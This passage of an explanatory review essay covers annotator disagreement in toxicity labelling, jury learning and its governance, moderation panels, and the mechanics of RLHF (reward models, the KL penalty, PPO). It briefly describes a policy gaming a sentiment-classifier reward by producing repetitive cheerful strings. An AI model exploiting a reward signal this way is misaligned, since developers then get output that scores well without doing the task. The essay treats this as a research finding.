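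DEM-MoE gives everyone missing from the training data the same random default annotator embedding, so the only information it has about a new person is their traits. Xu and colleagues found that it matched or beat jury learning on both familiar and new annotators. However, they compared the average prediction for each comment with the average rating, which lets errors about individuals cancel out. By this measure, the two models performed about equally on toxicity, although DEM-MoE was clearly ahead in the group results. The test shows that traits can help estimate what a set of new people will think on average, but not whether either model can predict an individual new person's ratings.

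### Filling the gaps with invented annotators

Xu and colleagues also tried to make up for missing groups by having language models play annotators. They described a person's traits to a model and asked it to rate the item as that person would. Llama 3.3, the best of the four they tried, had these errors:

| Dataset | Always predicting the average | Llama 3.3 playing the annotator |
|---|---|---|
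| Chatbot safety | 0.829 | 0.488 |
| Toxicity | 1.045 | 0.927 |
| Offensiveness | 0.815 | 0.778 |
| Politeness | 0.846 | 0.933 |
| Doctors' communication | 0.873 | 1.015 |

Xu and colleagues call this moderate alignment with human ratings. On the last two datasets, however, predicting the same average rating for every text and person would have worked better.

Adding invented ratings to the training data improved DEM-MoE on offensiveness and safety, made little difference on politeness, and did not help with doctors' communication. Randomly chosen invented people helped more than those chosen to represent different viewpoints, so the benefit may come mostly from more training data and less from adding missing views. Xu and colleagues warn that invented ratings can stereotype minority groups and should never replace real people's answers.

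### Which datasets reward modelling individuals

*Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2024) compared methods on seven datasets. The simplest, a "user token", adds one learned symbol to the text to identify the annotator. The table gives F1 scores, here from 0 to 100, for predicting individual labels. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

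| Dataset | Agreement | Labels per annotator | Text only | User token | Separate final layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab (hate speech) | 0.25 | 4,807 | 68.5 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 0.27 | 2,576 | 68.6 | 70.2 | 68.3 |
| HS-Brexit (hate speech) | 0.35 | 1,120 | 68.6 | 77.6 | 71.7 |
| MD-Agreement (offensiveness) | 0.36 | 66 | 73.0 | 77.7 | 75.7 |
| ArMIS (sexism) | 0.52 | 943 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 56.6 |
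| Social Chemistry (social norms) | 0.58 | 47 | 53.3 | 58.5 | 53.5 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse of chatbots) | 0.65 | 1,521 | 85.9 | 88.5 | 82.3 |

The user token beat the text-only model on every dataset. Its largest gains, of eight and nine points, came on two hate speech datasets with low agreement. This makes sense, because knowing the annotator can only help a model if the label depends on who gives it. When annotators agreed more, adding to the user token a summary of the texts each person had labelled positive and negative worked slightly better, but the difference was more than half a point only on Social Chemistry.

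Sarumi and colleagues then cut the datasets down to various sizes. In pools of up to 18 annotators, the number of labels per annotator correlated most strongly with the improvement (0.42), and gains usually levelled off after a couple of hundred labels each. In larger pools they found no significant correlation. Still, the toxicity annotators gave only 20 ratings each, far fewer than the point where gains levelled off, so jury learning would probably improve a good deal if the same people gave more.

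Predicting individual annotators better does not always mean predicting the majority better. On HS-Brexit and ArMIS, the text-only model was the best at predicting the majority label, although it was worse at predicting individual annotators' labels.

### Do demographic traits help?

Researchers disagree about whether annotators' traits help predict their ratings, partly because they measure different things. In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues trained a model in which annotators with the same trait shared a layer, testing one trait at a time. The model predicted toxicity ratings no better than when they assigned annotators to groups at random, and they concluded that such traits do not explain how people annotate.

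Zhang and Çöltekin object that one trait is too crude, so they used eight together. They trained their model to place two people's profiles close together when both gave the same comment the same label, and further apart when they did not. Their model scored 0.645 on toxicity, against 0.486 for a model trained on majority labels and 0.543 for the model with separate final layers.

Neither of these comparisons is a fair test of whether the traits matter. The first model was trained on majority labels but tested on individual ones, and the second had too little data per person. Detailed profiles could also let a model identify individual annotators. Xu and colleagues counted 2,523 combinations of just six traits among some 17,000 toxicity annotators, or about seven people per combination. With eight traits and the 4,408 annotators in Zhang and Çöltekin's selection, many profiles probably fit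 only one person. About two thirds of Zhang and Çöltekin's test annotators had also appeared in training, so a model could have learned those people's habits and used their profiles to recognize them. Giving each annotator somebody else's profile, and keeping it the same in both training and testing, would show whether this happened. If the model did just as well, the traits themselves would not be the reason.

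Jaggi and colleagues' results are closer to Orlikowski's. They gave four language or embedding models different sets of facts about each annotator. Once a model had the person's past ratings and their answers to a survey about their online life, adding their true traits reduced the error by only 0.01 in three of the four. In the fourth, which was the most accurate, the error fell from 0.69 to 0.61. That model also did worse with past ratings and survey answers together (0.69) than with past ratings alone (0.66), so differences of a few hundredths may be noise. Adding traits guessed from the other information, instead of the true ones, reduced its error to 0.66, even though the guesses were right only 47% of the time for race and 63% for gender. The guesses added no new facts about the person, since they were based on information the model already had.

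*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. It splits a person's judgment into three parts: what people in general think of the text, a shift associated with the person's background, and a remainder specific to that person. Knowing the person's traits can improve the estimate of the first two parts but not the third. Averaging the judgments of *n* people keeps the first two parts and reduces the remainder's contribution to the squared error to *σ*²/*n*, where *σ*² is the remainder's variance.

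Suppose the remainder has a variance of 0.20, and knowing people's traits cuts the rest of the squared error from 0.03 to 0.02. For one person, the total falls from 0.23 to 0.22, which is easy to miss. For an average of ten people, it falls by a fifth, from 0.05 to 0.04.

Their three datasets are consistent with this. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people judging the same text, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. The models they trained predicted 58.3% of individual judgments correctly without traits and 58.0% with them, on a measure where guessing gets 50%. Asking the model to reason about the person's background before predicting lowered this to 56.5%. But with such reasoning, the squared error in predicting what share of the whole population would find a text offensive fell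 from 0.120 to 0.075.

Part of that last gain may be an artefact. A model given no information about the annotators tends to give the same yes or no for all of them, so its estimated share is close to 0% or 100% even when people are evenly split. Any information that makes its answers vary will move the estimate toward the middle. When Wang and colleagues scored only which side had the majority, traits improved the trained models from 68.4% to 68.6%. But traits also helped when the models estimated the share directly, which this artefact does not explain.

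A developer can reasonably conclude that a person's past ratings predict their future ratings better than their traits do. Traits are useful for predicting averages over many people, and for predicting the ratings of people who have not rated anything yet.

### Where the predictions go wrong

Gordon and colleagues recognise that a model which borrows information between people can borrow too much, and the danger is greatest for people with few ratings. A standard statistical result shows how this works. Suppose the views of people in a group spread around the group's average with variance *τ*², and each single rating varies around the person's own view with variance *σ*². The best estimate of someone's view after *n* ratings gives their own record a weight of

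*nτ*² / (*nτ*² + *σ*²)

and the group's average the rest. Take *τ* = 0.5 and *σ* = 0.8 points. With 20 ratings the person's own record gets 89% of the weight, so the model can learn how strict they are in general. But if only two of those 20 comments were about religion, their record on that subject gets 44%, and the estimate lies more than halfway towards the group. Jury learning does not apply this formula, but any model that predicts well from so few ratings has to make a similar compromise. An annotator who disagrees with their group about one subject will therefore look more typical than they are, and they may be exactly the person a developer wanted on the jury.

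Rare combinations of traits make this worse, because there is little data on those groups. The test set had only 54 Hispanic conservative men. The model can rely on patterns it learned for Hispanic people, men and conservatives separately, but these may be wrong for people who are all three. DEM-MoE does not represent such combinations explicitly either. Xu and colleagues say that groups with more annotations were easier to predict, but they report a positive correlation, 0.40, between a group's error and its number of annotations. That would mean groups with more annotations were harder to predict, so the sign is probably a mistake.

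Modelling cannot remove the errors caused by annotators' inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues tried and failed to predict which people would contradict themselves from their demographics, psychology and behaviour. Inconsistency depended heavily on the subject as well as the person. A developer therefore cannot use these traits to identify the jurors whose predictions are least reliable.

Average error will not reveal most of these failures. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Multi-Annotator Tendency Learning* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) proposes checking whether a model reproduces who agrees with whom. The method builds one table of the agreement between every pair of annotators and another from the model's predictions. The score is the size of the difference between the tables divided by the size of the first, so 0 is perfect. On judgments of how safe a street looks, two models predicted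 individual answers about equally well, with accuracies of 0.47 and 0.46, but scored 0.36 and 0.29 on this measure. A jury depends on these patterns because, if the model makes jurors too alike, they will show more consensus than the real people would have reached. The toxicity data would allow only a crude version of the check, since most pairs of annotators share at most one batch of 20 comments.

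## Choosing the jury and computing its verdict

In jury learning, a model can predict how every annotator would rate a comment, and whoever runs the classifier, typically a moderator or a developer, decides whose predictions count. They write a jury composition, which sets how many seats go to annotators with which traits, and the software uses it to compute a verdict on each new comment.

### From twelve seats to one verdict

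Gordon and colleagues use twelve seats by default, as American courts do, but a jury can be any size the dataset can fill. For each seat, the moderator fills in a "juror sheet" with a single trait, such as being Black, or several, such as being a Black LGBTQ+ woman. In Stanford HAI's example, someone running a forum for parents might want women in half the seats, parents in eight, and a mix of people with high school and advanced degrees.

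The software then works through four steps for each comment:

1. It predicts every annotator's rating on the dataset's scale from 0 to 4.
2. It draws 100 juries at random, all of which fit the composition.
3. It averages the twelve predicted ratings within each jury.
4. It takes the median of the 100 averages, which is the middle value when they stand in order. If the median is 1 or more, the verdict is "toxic".

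Statisticians call this a median of means. Suppose there are only five juries, with averages of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.6. The median is 1.1 and the mean is 1.32, so both give "toxic". If the middle jury had averaged 0.95, the median would give "not toxic", but the mean would still give "toxic" because the unusually high last jury pulls it up to 1.29.

When annotators choose between categories instead of giving scores, each jury takes a majority vote. Averaging and voting can produce different verdicts. If eight jurors rate a comment 0.5 and four rate it 2.5, the average is 1.17, which makes it toxic, but a vote would clear it by eight to four. Averaging lets people with strong views outweigh a larger number with mild ones, so a targeted group with four seats can sometimes get a comment removed when it would lose a vote.

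### What the median resists

According to Gordon and colleagues, taking the median across juries limits the error in the verdict when the model is wrong about a few jurors, but much less when it is wrong about most of them. If the model predicts one juror's rating three points too high, the average for any 12-person jury that includes that juror rises by a quarter of a point. If the juror belongs to a group of 200 annotators that fills three seats on each jury, they sit on only one or two juries in every hundred, so the median barely moves.

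The protection is weaker for small groups. If a group has four annotators and three seats, each annotator sits on three quarters of the juries, and an error about any one of them carries through to the verdict. The interface rejects a jury composition if the dataset has too few people to fill it, but a group can be large enough to pass this check and still supply nearly the same jurors every time.

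The median also doesn't help with errors that all jurors share. If the model mistakes a sarcastic insult for a compliment, all 100 juries may agree on the wrong verdict.

With large groups, the median is very close to an average of the groups' mean predicted ratings, weighted by each group's share of the seats. A jury averaging 2.6 when the others are near 1 would be rare, because most of its twelve members would have to be unusual at once. Drawing many juries is therefore more useful for showing how much juries vary around the verdict than for computing it.

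The software reports the share of juries that reached each verdict. In the five-jury example, three of the five juries average at least 1, so 60% reach the verdict "toxic". A share near 50% means the verdict depends on which members of each group happened to get a seat.

"85% of juries" is the share of juries that would call the comment toxic, not the chance that it is toxic, and it leaves out uncertainty in the model's predictions. The share also depends on jury size. Suppose the model predicts that half of the eligible annotators would rate a comment 0 and the other half 2.5. About 81% of twelve-person juries would call the comment toxic, though only half of the annotators would. With 48 seats the share rises to about 90%, because larger juries differ less from one another.

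### Juries that depend on the comment

A moderator may want different people to judge different comments. Gordon and colleagues compare this to academic peer review, where editors pick reviewers to suit each paper. In their example, six seats stay fixed, and the other six go to women if a tweet contains "#metoo" or to Black jurors if it contains "#blm".

Conditional juries give more say to the people a comment targets, in line with Fleisig and colleagues' argument. They do this only for comments that target those people, whereas giving women extra seats on every jury would also increase their say over jokes about football.

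However, the rule that assigns the seats can make its own mistakes. A hashtag shows a tweet's topic but not whom it attacks, and many attacks on women contain no hashtag. In the example code, the "#blm" rule applies only if the tweet does not contain "#metoo", so a tweet with both gets six extra women and no seats reserved for Black jurors. Gordon and colleagues suggest that software could sort comments by topic instead. This would catch more of the relevant comments, but a sorting error would send a comment to the wrong jury.

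They also describe a fictional news-sharing site whose founder and members agree to fill four jury seats based on the section where a post appears, such as women's rights. This is cruder than choosing jurors based on the post's text, but users can see which rule applies to their posts and why.

### The smallest change that reverses a verdict

The software can search for a counterfactual jury, the composition closest to the current one that gives the opposite verdict. The result can show someone whose comment a filter removed whether a slightly different jury would have kept it.

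Suppose one group's average predicted rating for a comment is 0.6 and another's is 1.6. With eight seats for the first group and four for the second, the jury's average is

(8 × 0.6 + 4 × 1.6) / 12 = 0.93,

so the comment is not toxic. Moving one seat to the second group gives

(7 × 0.6 + 5 × 1.6) / 12 = 1.02,

and the comment becomes toxic. The original verdict depended on a single seat.

With more groups, there are many ways to move seats, and the software needs a definition of "closest". Let *p*ₖ be the number of seats that group *k* has now, *q*ₖ the number it would have on the new jury, and *s*ₖ the group's average predicted rating. To turn a "not toxic" verdict into "toxic", the software chooses the *q*ₖ that minimise

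Σ (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)²

subject to three conditions: the *q*ₖ add up to 12, none is negative, and Σ *q*ₖ*s*ₖ / 12 is greater than 1. Because the quantity to minimise contains squares, this is called a quadratic program. In the example, each group's seats change by one, so the total is 1² + 1² = 2.

Squaring penalizes a large change to one group more than small changes to several. Moving two seats from one group to another gives a penalty of 2² + 2² = 8. Moving one seat in each of three separate pairs of groups gives a penalty of only 6, so the program would select this change even though it moves more seats. A person who asks for the "smallest" change probably means the fewest seats moved, so the result may surprise them.

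Gordon and colleagues say that convex optimisation, a fast standard method, can solve the program. Strictly, this works only if groups can hold fractions of a seat. Requiring whole seats makes the problem harder in general, but with a few groups it is small enough to solve by checking every allocation. For example, twelve seats can be divided among five groups in 1,820 ways.

No counterfactual jury exists if every group's average is below 1, because no division of seats will then lead to a verdict of toxic. A user who blames the jury's make-up for the original verdict is mistaken, at least about those groups.

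### What eighteen moderators chose

To find out what juries people would choose, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators, mostly from the chat platform Discord. The study was an online survey about a made-up platform called YourPlatform, though the paper's abstract calls it a "field evaluation". Each moderator saw a sample of comments and filled twelve jury seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries, leaving out two because the moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone".

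The dataset's "implicit jury", the average make-up of the annotators behind each comment, was 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times its share of non-White jurors, or about nine out of twelve, and 31.5 times its share of non-binary jurors. The second ratio is so high partly because very few of the dataset's annotators were non-binary, which also means that the same few people would fill those seats repeatedly.

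When asked for their reasons, 13 of the 16 mentioned diversity, equal representation or fairness, and 10 said they had prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted. The form may also have influenced them. It listed seven options for race, only one of which was White, and four for gender. Someone who spread the seats evenly across the options would have picked about ten non-White and three non-binary jurors. With fewer categories on the form, people with the same aims might have chosen quite different juries.

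After the survey, the researchers ran each jury on the test comments and compared its verdicts with those of a standard classifier. The juries changed an average of 13.6% of decisions, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points between moderators. They attribute this to the greater diversity of the juries, but the comparison changed both the make-up of the jury and the model. Jury learning also predicted ratings more accurately than the standard classifier for the dataset's own mix of annotators, so the two would have disagreed on some comments whatever jury the moderators chose. The study did not include a jury with the same make-up as the dataset, which would have separated the two effects.

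Two annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments whose verdict changed, compared with 37.2% of the time about the rest. This gap may mean that the juries were bringing in minority views. But any two classifiers that differ slightly would probably produce such a gap, because comments near the cut-off are the most likely to change verdict, and annotators tend to disagree about them.

There is better evidence that the standard classifier represented the chosen jurors badly. Its predictions of their ratings were off by 1.05 points on average, compared with 0.62 for jury learning. But the moderators never saw their juries' verdicts, so the study can't show whether they would have wanted to use them.

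The survey also asked how legitimate each kind of algorithm seemed, meaning how willing people would be to defer to it. Gordon and colleagues reported those results in a supplement, along with a repeat of the study with ordinary users. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) surveyed Facebook users about decisions by paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels and juries of real users. They rated expert panels as more legitimate than either algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with a decision mattered more than who had made it. A predicted jury is partly an algorithm and partly a jury, so there is little reason to expect users to accept its decisions just because the platform calls it a jury.

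### Who picks the jurors

Jury learning gives a moderator a lot of power, because one person can choose all twelve jurors. In an American court, the two sides argue over who sits on the jury. Gordon and colleagues concede that someone could deliberately leave out a relevant group, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier.

They reply that every classifier already reflects somebody's views, and that people can challenge an open choice more easily than a hidden one. They want platforms to publish their jury compositions and put the interface online, so anyone can see how a different jury would have decided. They compare the resulting arguments over jury composition to a Batson challenge, in which a party to an American trial objects that the other side removed jurors for impermissible reasons.

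Outsiders can see from a published composition which jury the platform chose, but not how it chose it. An operator could try one jury after another until the comments they care about got the verdicts they wanted, and the counterfactual search would make this quicker. The founder of the fictional news site does something similar with good intentions. She builds a jury that she thinks represents her members and is encouraged when its decisions make more sense to her and to them. She brings in other members to agree on a jury only afterwards. Three of the 16 moderators also based their choices partly on whether a group was likely to find the same comments toxic as other groups did.

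Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three reasons for a developer to follow annotators' judgments. Annotators may stand in for the developer, who has no time to judge every case. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide, whether or not the developer agrees. Coyne places jury learning in this third category, and argues that annotators can have such authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population, and probably only if the developer has agreed to be bound by them. Annotators chosen because they agree with the developer lose that authority, so by this standard a jury that a moderator adjusts until its verdicts look right has very little of it.

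The moderators' juries are easier to defend as a source of evidence. Seven moderators said they gave seats to groups with relevant experience or knowledge. Coyne notes that when annotators supply evidence about harm, having a wide range of annotators matters more than matching the population, since people outside a group may not foresee how something will hurt it. That would justify giving a small group far more seats than its share of the population. But a platform that does this should defend its verdicts by saying that these jurors know more about the harm, not that its community has decided.

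The distinction matters when a decision goes badly and people ask who is responsible. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents decisions as the annotators' own while keeping control of them. Gordon and colleagues raise the same worry about jury learning, which a platform could use to avoid taking a position and then to escape blame. They answer that organisations remain responsible for what their classifiers do. That seems right, but nothing in the method enforces it. The platform still chooses the jurors, sets the cut-off and decides which comments the jury sees, and it can respond to a user's complaint by saying that twelve people voted on the decision.

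### Traits as a stand-in for views

A moderator who reserves four seats for women presumably wants certain views on the jury and expects women to hold them, but many will not. Gordon and colleagues recognise the danger of drawing conclusions about individuals from facts about their group, which they call the ecological fallacy. To guard against it, they modelled individuals and designed the interface to show how each juror compares with others in the same group.

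This helps the moderator more than it helps a juror who disagrees with the rest of their group. Since the verdict is close to a weighted average of the groups' mean ratings, a woman whose views are unusual among women affects it only through her small share of the women's average. Gordon and colleagues admit part of the problem, which is that taking the median ignores juries that might be outliers. A moderator can name a particular person for a seat, but has to know whom to look for.

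Choosing jurors by trait also gives only weak control over a jury's views because, as Wang and colleagues found, any one trait explains little of the variation between people. Moving a seat or two between groups will therefore make little difference for most comments. It matters mainly for comments close to the cut-off or about one of the groups.

A developer could instead choose jurors by how they judge. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) describes a moderation system that draws on 100 annotator profiles, picked to cover the full range from very strict to very lenient. The profiles come from five bands of annotators, grouped by how severely they rated, with between 17 and 24 taken from each band.

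Choosing jurors by strictness requires no information about race, gender or religion, so it also avoids some of the privacy problems, but it gives the person in charge even more control. Seating eight strict jurors instead of four has almost the same effect as lowering the cut-off for toxicity, and is harder to notice. A juror's overall strictness also doesn't show which subjects they are strict about, which was the reason for wanting members of the targeted group.

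### Jurors who never meet

Unlike members of a real jury, predicted jurors cannot hear each other's arguments and change their minds. Gordon and colleagues respond that they borrow only two features of juries, the group vote and the selection of members. They add that discussion can do harm as well as good, since it sometimes leads groups to more extreme positions.

That is a fair defence of a filter that has to process thousands of comments an hour. But discussion would be most useful for the comments where jury learning changes the verdict. If two people disagree because one missed a reference, a short conversation would settle it, whereas the model predicts both ratings and averages them.

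The jurors have not agreed to serve, either. Annotators in the toxicity dataset were paid to rate a small batch of comments. Years later, a platform can predict their votes on any number of comments they have never seen, and they cannot correct a prediction or withdraw. Gordon and colleagues treat this mainly as a privacy problem. They suggest warning annotators that others may be able to recover their personal details, and using differential privacy, a family of techniques that limit how much anyone can learn about one person from a trained model.

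The interface lets a moderator open any juror's record and see that person's traits and all their past ratings. Gordon and colleagues want platforms to publish an interactive version, which could expose those records to everyone. They call the balance between accountability and jurors' privacy an open question. A public version that showed only jury compositions and verdicts would be safer, but users could not check the predictions against jurors' records.

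### Sending disputed cases to people

There seems to be no public account of a platform using jury learning on live comments. In his doctoral dissertation, *Human-AI interaction under societal disagreement*, Gordon (2023) still describes the jury learning interface as "exploratory". The founder of the fictional news site tests the jury privately, then uses it to decide which comments human moderators should look at first, but the jury does not remove any comments by itself.

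*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea of using predicted votes to direct real people's attention. On Reddit, volunteer moderators usually decide cases alone, and members of the same team often disagree (one earlier audit found a disagreement rate of 23%). Having several moderators review every case would make decisions more consistent but take too much time. Venire predicts how each moderator on the team would vote and recommends a panel when it expects disagreement. The real moderators then vote and can leave one another notes about the case.

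The researchers first tested the method in simulations on the same toxicity dataset that Gordon and colleagues used. One randomly chosen annotator made the initial decision. If the case went to a panel, a second annotator voted, and a third broke any tie. They checked how often the outcome matched the majority vote of all five annotators.

The best approach was to call a panel when the first decision went against the predicted majority. This gave nearly the full benefit of reviewing every case while sending just over 30% of cases to a panel. Calling panels for the cases with the most predicted disagreement did little to improve consistency, because a panel is only slightly more likely than one moderator to side with the majority when the team is closely divided. If 60% of a team would remove a comment, one moderator sides with the majority 60% of the time, and a panel of three does so 65%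 of the time. But if 90% would remove it and the first moderator voted to keep it, two more moderators will overturn that decision 81% of the time.

Koshy and colleagues therefore count a decision as better when it matches the majority, which is almost the opposite of jury learning's purpose. A moderator who is right when the rest of the team is wrong would count as inconsistent. Venire does at least let that moderator make the case to colleagues. In interviews before the system was built, three of eight moderators said uncovering disagreements could lead a team to change its rules.

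The results were weaker on a more realistic task. Crowdworkers applied a rule against rudeness from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Each training comment had only one label, as in a real moderation log. The system had to send about 60% of cases to a panel to get close to the benefit of sending them all.

Koshy and colleagues also report that the model and humans were each 62% accurate at predicting which comments would divide people. Always predicting agreement would have been nearly as accurate, since the reported precision and recall imply that people largely agreed on about 61% of the comments. The model was somewhat better than chance at ranking comments from least to most divisive, with an ROC AUC of 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5.

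Six moderators from other communities tried Venire for about 20 minutes each. They acted as new r/ChangeMyView moderators and reviewed real comments in a test queue, so their decisions did not affect the forum. All six called panels when they were unsure. Five said that the predictions influenced whether they called one, most often because a prediction differed from their own judgment. Four used a matching prediction as a reason not to bother their colleagues.

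One moderator said that if they were unsure and the model seemed certain, they would probably skip the panel and follow the model. The team's predicted votes would then replace the discussion that Venire was meant to start. In the earlier interviews, moderators had also worried about extra work and delay, and one pointed out that after three days a decision on a post hardly matters. Another suggested letting the first decision stand and using panels only for appeals, which would avoid delaying the queue and reserve discussion for contested cases.

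## Training a reward model on comparisons and an agent on the reward

Unlike a comment filter, which judges text that other people have written, a policy writes its own text, and training has to score every output it tries. Ziegler and colleagues trained policies that each wrote two million outputs, far more than people could read. The researchers therefore collected at most 60,000 human judgments for each policy, fitted a reward model to them, and used it to score everything else.

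*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that agents can learn simulated robot tasks and Atari games from human comparisons. Annotators watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one with the better behaviour. A reward model learned to predict their choices while the agent trained on its scores, so people judged less than 1% of what the agent did. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true score. The Atari agents needed 5,500 comparisons and had more mixed results. The method also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright, a behaviour nobody had a formula for, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. The researchers made those comparisons themselves, so the backflip shows how little feedback is enough when the people giving it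 know what they want, but it is weaker evidence about feedback from a crowd.

### From choices to scores

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in a version with 774 million parameters. They worked in four steps:

1. The starting model writes four outputs for each prompt, and an annotator picks the best.
2. The researchers fit a reward model to these choices.
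3. They train the policy, which begins as a copy of the starting model, to earn high rewards without moving too far from where it began.
4. Optionally, annotators go on judging the policy's new outputs, and the researchers retrain the reward model on the additional choices.

The reward model also begins as a copy of GPT-2, because scoring a summary requires some grasp of language. The researchers give it a new final layer that produces a single number, the reward *r*. To compare rewards with annotators' choices, they convert the four rewards into probabilities. The predicted probability that an annotator picks output *k* is

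exp(*r*ₖ) / Σ exp(*r*ᵢ), summed over all four outputs.

Suppose the rewards are 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and the annotator picks the first output. Its predicted probability is 2.718 / 5.974 = 0.455. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, 0.787. If the annotator had picked the last output, the probability would be 0.102 and the loss 2.287. A reward model that scored all four outputs equally would have a loss of 1.386, so this one has learned something if annotators usually pick the first. (The paper prints the loss without its minus sign. Anyone who minimised the printed version would teach the reward model to give low scores to the outputs that annotators chose.)

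With two outputs, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which Christiano and colleagues used. An output whose reward is 0.5 higher than the other's should win 62% of comparisons.

Adding 10 to all four rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between rewards matter. Ziegler and colleagues fixed the scale by adjusting the rewards to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's outputs. They trained on each human judgment only once, because a model this large can easily memorise such a small dataset.

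### The KL penalty

A policy trained on the reward alone soon stops writing ordinary language. When Ziegler and colleagues used an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward, the policy produced strings of cheerful words such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier scored them highly because it had been trained on real reviews, which contained no such text.

To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward:

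*R* = *r* − *β* log(*π* / *ρ*),

where *π* is the probability that the policy gives the output, *ρ* is the probability that the starting model gives it, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Take an output with a reward of 1.2 that has become 20 times likelier than it was before training. With *β* = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20 = 0.30, which leaves 0.90. An output that has become half as likely gets a small bonus of 0.07 instead. Averaged over everything the policy writes, log(*π* / *ρ*) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It is never negative, so on average the policy always pays for moving.

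The penalty keeps outputs varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. In one experiment, annotators judged only how happy a continuation of a story was, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the story coherent and on topic. The standard of coherence therefore came from the starting model and its training data rather than from the annotators.

For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues fixed *β* at 0.03 or 0.1, depending on the dataset. But two runs with the same *β* could end up at quite different distances from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. For the story experiments, they instead set a target distance and adjusted *β* at each update, raising it by up to 2% when the policy had moved too far and lowering it when the policy was too close. The target for happy continuations was a KL divergence of 10. Spread over the 24 tokens (words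 or pieces of words) in a continuation, this means the policy typically gave each token about 1.5 times the probability that the starting model did.

### How the policy learns from its scores

Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed for robots and games. It repeats a short cycle:

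1. The policy writes a batch of outputs, and each gets its reward minus the penalty.
2. A second network estimates what reward to expect at each point in the text. The difference between the actual and the expected result is called the advantage.
3. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one.

Outputs are slow to produce, so it helps to learn from each batch several times. The danger is that repeated updates on the same few outputs change the policy too much and ruin it. PPO removes the incentive for large changes. Let *q* be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the batch, and *A* its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

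min(*qA*, clip(*q*)*A*),

where clip(*q*) holds *q* between 0.8 and 1.2. If *A* is 1, raising the token's probability by 20% increases this quantity from 1 to 1.2, and raising it further adds nothing. If *A* is −1, there is likewise nothing to gain from cutting the probability by more than 20%. But if an update has gone the wrong way and made a bad token 1.5 times likelier, the full −1.5 counts, so later updates still correct the mistake.

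Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. Clipping at 20% averaged 0.82. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74, and a version with neither averaged −0.39, largely because it collapsed on one task.

Ziegler and colleagues used a KL penalty as well as clipping because clipping only limits how much the policy changes within each batch. A training run on summaries took about 3,900 batches, so small changes could still add up and move the policy far from ordinary language. The penalty discourages this by comparing the policy with the original GPT-2 throughout training.

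### What the best possible policy looks like

There is an exact formula for the policy that earns the most reward after the penalty. It gives output *y* a probability proportional to

*ρ*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*) / *β*).

It multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose the starting model copies a sentence from the source in 10% of its summaries and paraphrases in the other 90%, and copied summaries have a reward 0.5 higher.

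| *β* | Factor in favour of copying | Share of summaries that copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 94% |
| 0.03 | 17 million | Nearly 100% |

If the rewards are on the scale of the choice formula, a gap of 0.5 means annotators would pick the copied summary only 62% of the time. At the values of *β* that Ziegler and colleagues used, a mild preference is enough to make the policy produce the preferred kind of summary almost every time.

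In the formula, the trained policy also depends heavily on the starting model. An output with zero probability at the start keeps zero probability whatever its reward, and a very rare one needs a large reward to become common. Annotators' judgments can therefore shift the policy among outputs the starting model might already write, but they work poorly for making very rare outputs common.

Real training only approaches this optimum. With the automatic sentiment reward and a smaller GPT-2, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the best reward possible at each distance from the starting model. After two million outputs, their policies still earned well below that reward, but longer training closed most of the gap.

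### Five thousand judgments for a happier story

In the style experiments, the policies continued short passages of fiction. One group of annotators chose the happiest of four continuations, and another chose the most vividly descriptive. The researchers trained each policy using 5,000 choices, then compared it with the untuned model on 1,024 new passages. Three annotators judged each comparison, and the majority preferred the happy policy's continuation 88% of the time and the descriptive policy's 86% of the time.

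Policies trained on 20,000 choices did little better than those trained on 5,000, winning 52% and 53% of comparisons with them. GPT-2 had presumably already learned to recognise cheerful and descriptive writing, and the judgments were needed only to show which of the two the researchers wanted.

The researchers trained another policy on an automatic substitute for human judgments, a classifier that had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Annotators preferred the policy trained on human choices 77% of the time.

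The samples suggest that the happy policy learned a fairly narrow solution. In one passage, three people walk up to a police station counter, and somebody smiles in all three printed continuations.

### Summaries that copy

Summarizing was harder. Ziegler and colleagues used Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and trained on 60,000 judgments for each. Three annotators again judged each comparison, and the table shows how often the majority preferred the resulting policy's summaries.

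| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| The untuned model | 96% | 91% |
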